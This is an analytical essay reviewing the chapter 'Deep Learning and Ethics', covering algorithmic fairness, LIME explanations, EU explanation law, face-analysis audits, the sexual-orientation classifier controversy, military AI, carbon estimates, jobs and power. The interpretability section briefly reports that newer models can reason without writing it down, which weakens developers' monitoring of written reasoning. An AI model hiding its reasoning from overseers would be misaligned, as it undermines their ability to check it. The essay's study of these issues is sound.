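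Three of the four policies may also require the bank to know each applicant's group and treat the groups differently. This is awkward for LaCroix and Prince, who write that it is "illegitimate to use race as a feature for recidivism prediction". They also admit that nobody can tell whether a system is unfair to a community without knowing who belongs to it, and that this is especially hard for characteristics that datasets often omit, such as sexuality, disability or religion.

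The two positions are compatible if designers use race only to train and test the model. Two defendants with the same record would then get the same score whatever their race. Group-specific thresholds, however, let race affect the decision about a particular person. Green notes that in the United States, a higher risk threshold for black defendants would often violate the law against disparate treatment. The chapter lists changing thresholds as a remedy without mentioning this legal obstacle.

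### Transparency and explanation

A system can be biased without anybody noticing, especially if nobody can see how it works. LaCroix and Prince call a system *transparent* if all the details of its operation are known, and *explainable* if humans can understand how it makes decisions. They take three levels of transparency from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. *Functional* transparency means knowing the rules that map inputs to outputs, *structural* transparency means knowing how the code implements those rules, and *run* transparency means knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved.

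"Deep Learning and Ethics" describes GPT3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, as functionally transparent because OpenAI published its architecture, though not its code or learned parameters. This seems generous. An architecture is like the general form of an equation, and trained networks differ mostly in their parameters. Someone who knows only GPT3's architecture can't work out how it will respond to a given sentence. Even someone who also had the parameters would struggle to say why it responded as it did, so explanation is a separate problem.

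A *local explanation* explains why a model gave one particular output, rather than how the whole model works. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the chapter's example, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME requires only the ability to run a model, without access to its internals.

Suppose a spam filter gives an email containing the words "free" and "trial" a 0.90 probability of being spam. LIME makes variants of the email by deleting words and runs the filter on each one. It gives less weight to variants that differ more from the original; here, each deletion divides the weight by three. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting errors on heavily weighted variants more.

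| Words kept | Filter's probability | Weight | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| free, trial | 0.90 | 1 | 0.875 |
| free | 0.70 | 1/3 | 0.775 |
| trial | 0.30 | 1/3 | 0.375 |
| neither | 0.50 | 1/9 | 0.275 |

The best-fitting formula starts at 0.275, adds 0.5 if "free" is present and adds 0.1 if "trial" is present. The coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 are the explanation. They mean that the filter flagged the email mostly because of "free" and slightly because of "trial".

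Such explanations can expose a bad model even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist class.

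In the spam example, the explanation also depends on how the analyst weights the variants. If all four have equal weight, the coefficient for "free" falls to 0.4 and the one for "trial" falls to zero, so "trial" drops out of the explanation even though the filter hasn't changed. Neither explanation captures how the filter treats "trial". The word raises the probability of spam by 0.2 when "free" is present and lowers it by 0.2 when it isn't, perhaps because emails about court cases are rarely spam. A formula that just adds up the words cannot represent this. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest reporting how well the simple formula fits.

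LIME's explanations can also vary by chance. An email with 50 different words has over a quadrillion possible variants, so LIME tries a random sample, and a second run may rank the words differently. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust" to this noise because distant variants get little weight. But giving them so little weight also leaves fewer variants that have much effect on the explanation. A dishonest developer could also manipulate the explanation. Emails with random gaps look odd, so the developer could build a model that recognises them and produces innocent-looking predictions only for those emails.

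LIME treats a model as a black box, while *interpretability* researchers study its internal activity. Their most ambitious aim has been to break a network into understandable parts and work out how these produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that the team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had shifted its focus towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

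Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding a model's parts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses a finding by the company Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. If so few neurons matter at a time, people may be able to study them individually, though this is still far from enough to explain a decision fully. LaCroix and Prince wrote in 2023 that it "remains to be seen" whether anyone can build complex systems that people fully understand, and the question is still open.

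### A legal right to an explanation

EU law may not entitle people to an explanation when an automated system turns them down. LaCroix and Prince write that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, suggests a right to "obtain an explanation of the decision reached", though a footnote in the chapter concedes that this right is debatable. The quoted words are in Recital 71, not Article 22. The recital is part of the law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create rights by itself. The online text *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises Article 22 as concerning the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal effects. Where the law permits such decisions, people can often ask for human intervention and contest the result, but the article does not mention an explanation.

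The EU Court of Justice has since found a right to an explanation in another article of the same law, Article 15, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. In Creel's terms, a company could make its system functionally transparent and still fail to explain it.

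The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. LIME seems well suited to this, and the chapter's figure presents it as a guide to which inputs to change. But LIME's simple formula is reliable only near the original case, so an applicant who needs a large change to get a loan may make the changes it indicates and still be refused.

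The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. Under Article 86, they can ask the organisation responsible to explain the main elements of the decision and the role a high-risk AI system played in it, even if a human made the final choice. Credit scoring counts as high-risk. The Act as adopted applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including those defining which systems are high-risk, on which Article 86 depends.

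## Empirical studies and forecasts: face analysis, misuse, energy, jobs and power

Empirical claims, unlike Chouldechova's equation, depend on the quality of the studies behind them. Some claims in *Deep Learning and Ethics* are well supported by the original studies, but others leave out an important qualification, and one figure is wrong by a factor of thousands.

### The Gender Shades audit

One of the better-supported claims is that face analysis works worst for darker-skinned women. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Two existing test sets were 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final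 decision on each person's skin type. The table gives the share of each group that the products misclassified.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

LaCroix and Prince cite the audit to illustrate intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages can combine into something worse than their sum. Microsoft's product misclassified 0% of lighter-skinned men, 1.7% of lighter-skinned women, 6.0% of darker-skinned men and 20.8% of darker-skinned women. If the effects of skin tone and gender simply added up, the last figure would be 7.7%. Differences in photo quality between countries don't explain the gap. Among the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality, Microsoft's product misclassified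 24% of darker-skinned women and nobody else.

The chapter also says that the algorithms were "trained primarily on lighter-skinned faces". The audit can't show this, because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the skew in public test sets. They suggest that the training data may have lacked certain facial shapes or styles of presentation, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis. The error rates are also out of date. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three companies released new versions within seven months, and that the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points.

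### The case study: what 91% means

The chapter's case study is a 2018 paper by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. They took 35,326 photographs from an American dating website, where users had said whether they were looking for men or women. An existing face recognition network turned each photograph into a long list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to predict sexual orientation from those numbers. With one photograph per person, the classifier scored 81% for men and 71% for women, and with five it scored 91% and 83%. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

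According to one headline quoted in the chapter, an AI could identify gay people "with 91 Percent Accuracy". The figure means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identifies which is gay 91% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This test doesn't match conditions outside the laboratory, where there is no guarantee that exactly one of two men is gay.

*Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to their critics, describes a more realistic case of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Nine of the ten men whom the model rated most likely to be gay were gay, as were 23 of the top 30 and 47 of the top 100. Labelling the top 100 as gay would therefore mislabel 53 straight men and miss 23 gay men. This would still be 92.4% accurate in the ordinary sense, because most of the straight men would be labelled correctly, but calling all 1,000 men straight would be 93% accurate.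 Kosinski and Wang themselves confuse the two measures elsewhere in the note, where they treat 91% as ordinary accuracy and concede that calling everyone straight would beat it.

When a group is rarer, a larger share of the people a classifier assigns to it are misclassified. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, suppose that 4% of people are gay and that a classifier correctly identifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. Nearly three quarters of the people it classifies as gay would be straight.

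### Six objections and a defence

LaCroix and Prince object that the photographs were mostly of white people, that fixed labels don't suit the fluidity of gender and sexuality, and that the obvious use of such a model is to persecute people where homosexuality is a crime. They also say that the model seems to rely on grooming, presentation and lifestyle rather than facial structure, that taking photographs and orientation labels from a dating website raises privacy concerns, and that Wang and Kosinski sought headlines. They give the paper's title as *Deep Neural Networks Can Detect Sexual Orientation from Faces*, call it an overstatement, and say that the networks cannot do this.

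The journal published the paper under a different title, which claims only that such networks do this more accurately than people. The reported scores support that comparison.

Kosinski and Wang accept some of the other points. All the people they studied were white, where the chapter says "mostly", and they left out bisexual people. These facts limit how far the result extends but don't make it wrong for the people studied. They say that they used off-the-shelf tools to warn gay people about something companies and governments could already do. They add that Facebook stopped showing users' "likes" publicly by default within weeks of a 2013 paper by Kosinski on what likes reveal. LaCroix and Prince cite that paper without objection when they warn about political manipulation, although it too predicted sexual orientation, among other traits.

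The defence is weaker on how the researchers presented their work. Kosinski and Wang now insist that the study was never about the origins of sexual orientation. But Gelman and colleagues quote the paper as aiming partly to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation", and they find no evidence about those origins in the data.

### Faces or photographs

The main scientific dispute is over what the model detects. Wang and Kosinski pointed to face shape, which they linked to the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and how masculine or feminine a face becomes. Using only the outline of the face, they got a score above 70% for men and above 60% for women.

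In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a simpler explanation, based on a survey of 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. When one of two women is a lesbian and the other is straight, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight is correct 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on topics such as hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raises the score to 70%, compared with the network's 71% from one photograph. They give no such figure for men, for whom the network did better. The survey shows that self-presentation could account for the network's score, but not that the network used it. As for the outline of the face, they note that a selfie taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and they suspect that straight men take more selfies from that angle.

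In *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis from the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2019) repeated the experiment with 20,910 dating photographs of people from many countries. The network scored 68% for men and 77% for women, so women were easier to classify this time. Leuner then reduced each photograph to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, which removed almost all detail of the jaw and nose. The scores were still 63% for men and 72% for women, about the same as those of a model that used only the positions of facial features. The outline of the face, which was central to Wang and Kosinski's argument, was among the weakest predictors.

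Some of Leuner's results count against the rival explanation. Among men, balancing the two groups for beards or for glasses made hardly any difference, and head angle was only weakly related to orientation. But Leuner had already discarded photographs taken from steep angles, which makes the head-angle result less informative. The thesis does not establish how much of the link between faces and orientation is due to biology and how much to presentation.

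The most telling evidence came from a later study, Dawei Wang's *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). Wang covered up dating photographs until only a thin border of background remained, and a classifier could still predict sexual orientation better than chance. It could also do so from three numbers giving the brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture. Hormones before birth can hardly explain why the background is predictive. Face shape may still contribute, but finding out would require photographs taken under identical conditions.

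An allegation about the 2018 data remains unresolved. In a blog post, *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Gelman passed on an anonymous reanalysis that reshuffled the published data and got scores below 57%. He had not checked it, and Wang and Kosinski had altered the shared data slightly to protect people's identities. The two later studies used separately collected photographs, so the basic finding doesn't depend on whether the allegation is true.

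"They cannot" is therefore too strong. Classifiers can sort dating photographs by sexual orientation better than chance, even if they do so by detecting differences in grooming. LaCroix and Prince would have been right to say that nobody has shown that the face itself gives people away, or that a model can reliably pick out gay people in a whole population. The distinction matters in practice. As Kosinski and Wang argue, exposure is no less dangerous if the clue is a hairstyle, and people who believe the software cannot work have less reason to worry about their photographs. The software's mistakes would not protect anyone from a government that trusted it.

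### War, fraud and privacy

For most other kinds of misuse, *Deep Learning and Ethics* relies on policy analysis and news reports. LaCroix and Prince warn of a military arms race in which states invest heavily, hide their work and suspect rivals of planning to deploy the technology first. They mention autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and targeted disinformation.

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir's targeting system Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released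 its findings by 26 November.

If the allegations are true, this would be closer to what LaCroix and Prince call automation bias, the expectation that a system's outputs are correct because they seem objective. It would not be a case of a weapon choosing its own targets. LaCroix and Prince treat automation bias as a side effect of wide adoption, separately from military misuse, but the two are hard to separate at a thousand targets a day, because the people who approve the strikes have little time to check each one.

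LaCroix and Prince expect AI to produce more convincing phishing emails and fake documents. They also think the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read meaning and humanity into a computer's words, makes people more vulnerable to romance scams. They describe these plausible mechanisms but don't estimate how much fraud AI causes.

In 1997, after an insurance group released health records without names or addresses, a student identified those of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by comparing them with public voter rolls. Weld was an unusually easy target because newspapers had reported his stay in hospital, but a combination of harmless details can still identify a person. Dawei Wang similarly found that masking and blurring photographs don't reliably hide sexual orientation, and argued that companies and governments should bear the burden of protecting people's privacy.

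LaCroix and Prince recommend technical safeguards such as computing on encrypted data and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result of a computation barely depends on any one person's data. These methods protect the people in a training set. They would not have helped the users of the dating website, whose photographs were public, or people whose photographs are later run through the finished model.

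### The carbon figure

LaCroix and Prince write that training a 213-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, emitted around 284 tonnes of CO2. An average person causes that much in about 57 years, based on their figure of five tonnes per person per year.

The figure comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Emma Strubell and colleagues, where it is the estimate for a *neural architecture search*, in which a computer tries thousands of designs to find a good one. Strubell and colleagues estimated that training the 213-million-parameter model once emits 192 pounds, or about 87 kilograms, so the chapter's figure is more than 3,000 times too high. A comparison with BLOOM, the other model that LaCroix and Prince mention, could have raised suspicions. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about 800 times as many, but its developers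 estimated that the electricity used to train it produced only 25 tonnes of emissions, partly because it was low-carbon French electricity.

The estimate of 284 tonnes was far too high, even for the search. David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated the emissions in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Google has an interest in a low number, but it had also run the search and had the records. Strubell and colleagues had assumed less efficient equipment and had not realised that the search tested its designs on a small version of the task.

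Today's systems still use a lot of energy. The French company Mistral reported in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) that its 123-billion-parameter model Large 2 had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions through training and 18 months of use, about 70 times the chapter's figure of 284 tonnes. A single use emits very little by comparison. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives 0.24 watt-hours and 0.03 grams of CO2 for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant, so more than nine billion such requests would emit 284 tonnes. These figures exclude training, and the emissions figure is lower because Google counts the clean energy it buys. Still, companies now publish some figures for closed models, whereas LaCroix and Prince wrote in 2023 that "we know nothing" about the environmental impact of such models.

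### Jobs

The chapter cites a forecast from the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey that AI could displace up to 30% of the world's workers, or 10 to 800 million people, between 2016 and 2030. The original report, *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (Manyika and colleagues, 2017), covers automation in general, including industrial robots. Its range reflects different assumptions about how quickly employers adopt the technology.

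The top of the range is 80 times the bottom. In one of the chapter's problems, LaCroix and Prince say that a good forecast must be specific enough for people to know when it is wrong. By that standard, this forecast is poor, because almost any outcome except catastrophe or complete stagnation would fit it.

American data from late 2026 allow a rough comparison. The United States has about a twentieth of the world's workers, so its proportional share of McKinsey's range would be 500,000 to 40 million. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, which is below that range. But counting layoffs may miss most of the effect. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar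 jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from people employers never hired. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, and if it explained the whole gap, the result would be within the range, near the bottom.

LaCroix and Prince balance the forecast with the economist John Maynard Keynes's description of technological unemployment as a "temporary phase of maladjustment". New technology can create work as well as destroy it. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs do little for a graduate who can't find a first office job, so the chapter's remark that new social programmes may be needed in the short term is more useful than its numbers.

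### Concentration of power

Larger models need more data and computing power, which favours companies that are already rich. LaCroix and Prince fear a feedback loop that concentrates wealth and power in a few corporations. As evidence, they cite *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), in which Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After deep learning took off in 2012, large technology firms and the top 50 universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences and crowded out lower-ranked universities. Ahmed and Wahed attribute this to unequal access to computing power.

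The study is good evidence about who gets to do research, but less direct evidence about wealth and political power. Conference papers have also become a worse measure of a company's strength since leading developers stopped publishing many of their methods. The chapter's own example is GPT4, whose workings OpenAI kept secret.

LaCroix and Prince report calls to "democratize" AI through open-source software and open science, so that more people can build and use it. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich criticises a different proposal with the same name, namely that the public should participate directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that participation takes time and money, which people have in unequal amounts, and that it duplicates existing institutions. He would rather make the agencies that already govern technology more democratic. His argument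 is not an objection to open-source software, but such software does little to make decisions about AI more democratic, since someone who can download a model still has no say in how a bank or a police force uses one.

Access has spread further than the feedback loop would suggest. Several companies now release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the best of these are some months behind the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among them on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A university that could never afford to train such a model can study and adapt it. But the university depends on a large company to train the model and give it away, and the company may not release the next one. Fraudsters can download the model too.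 LaCroix and Prince present openness as a remedy for concentrated power, but they warn in their passage on fraud that it makes AI systems easier to abuse.
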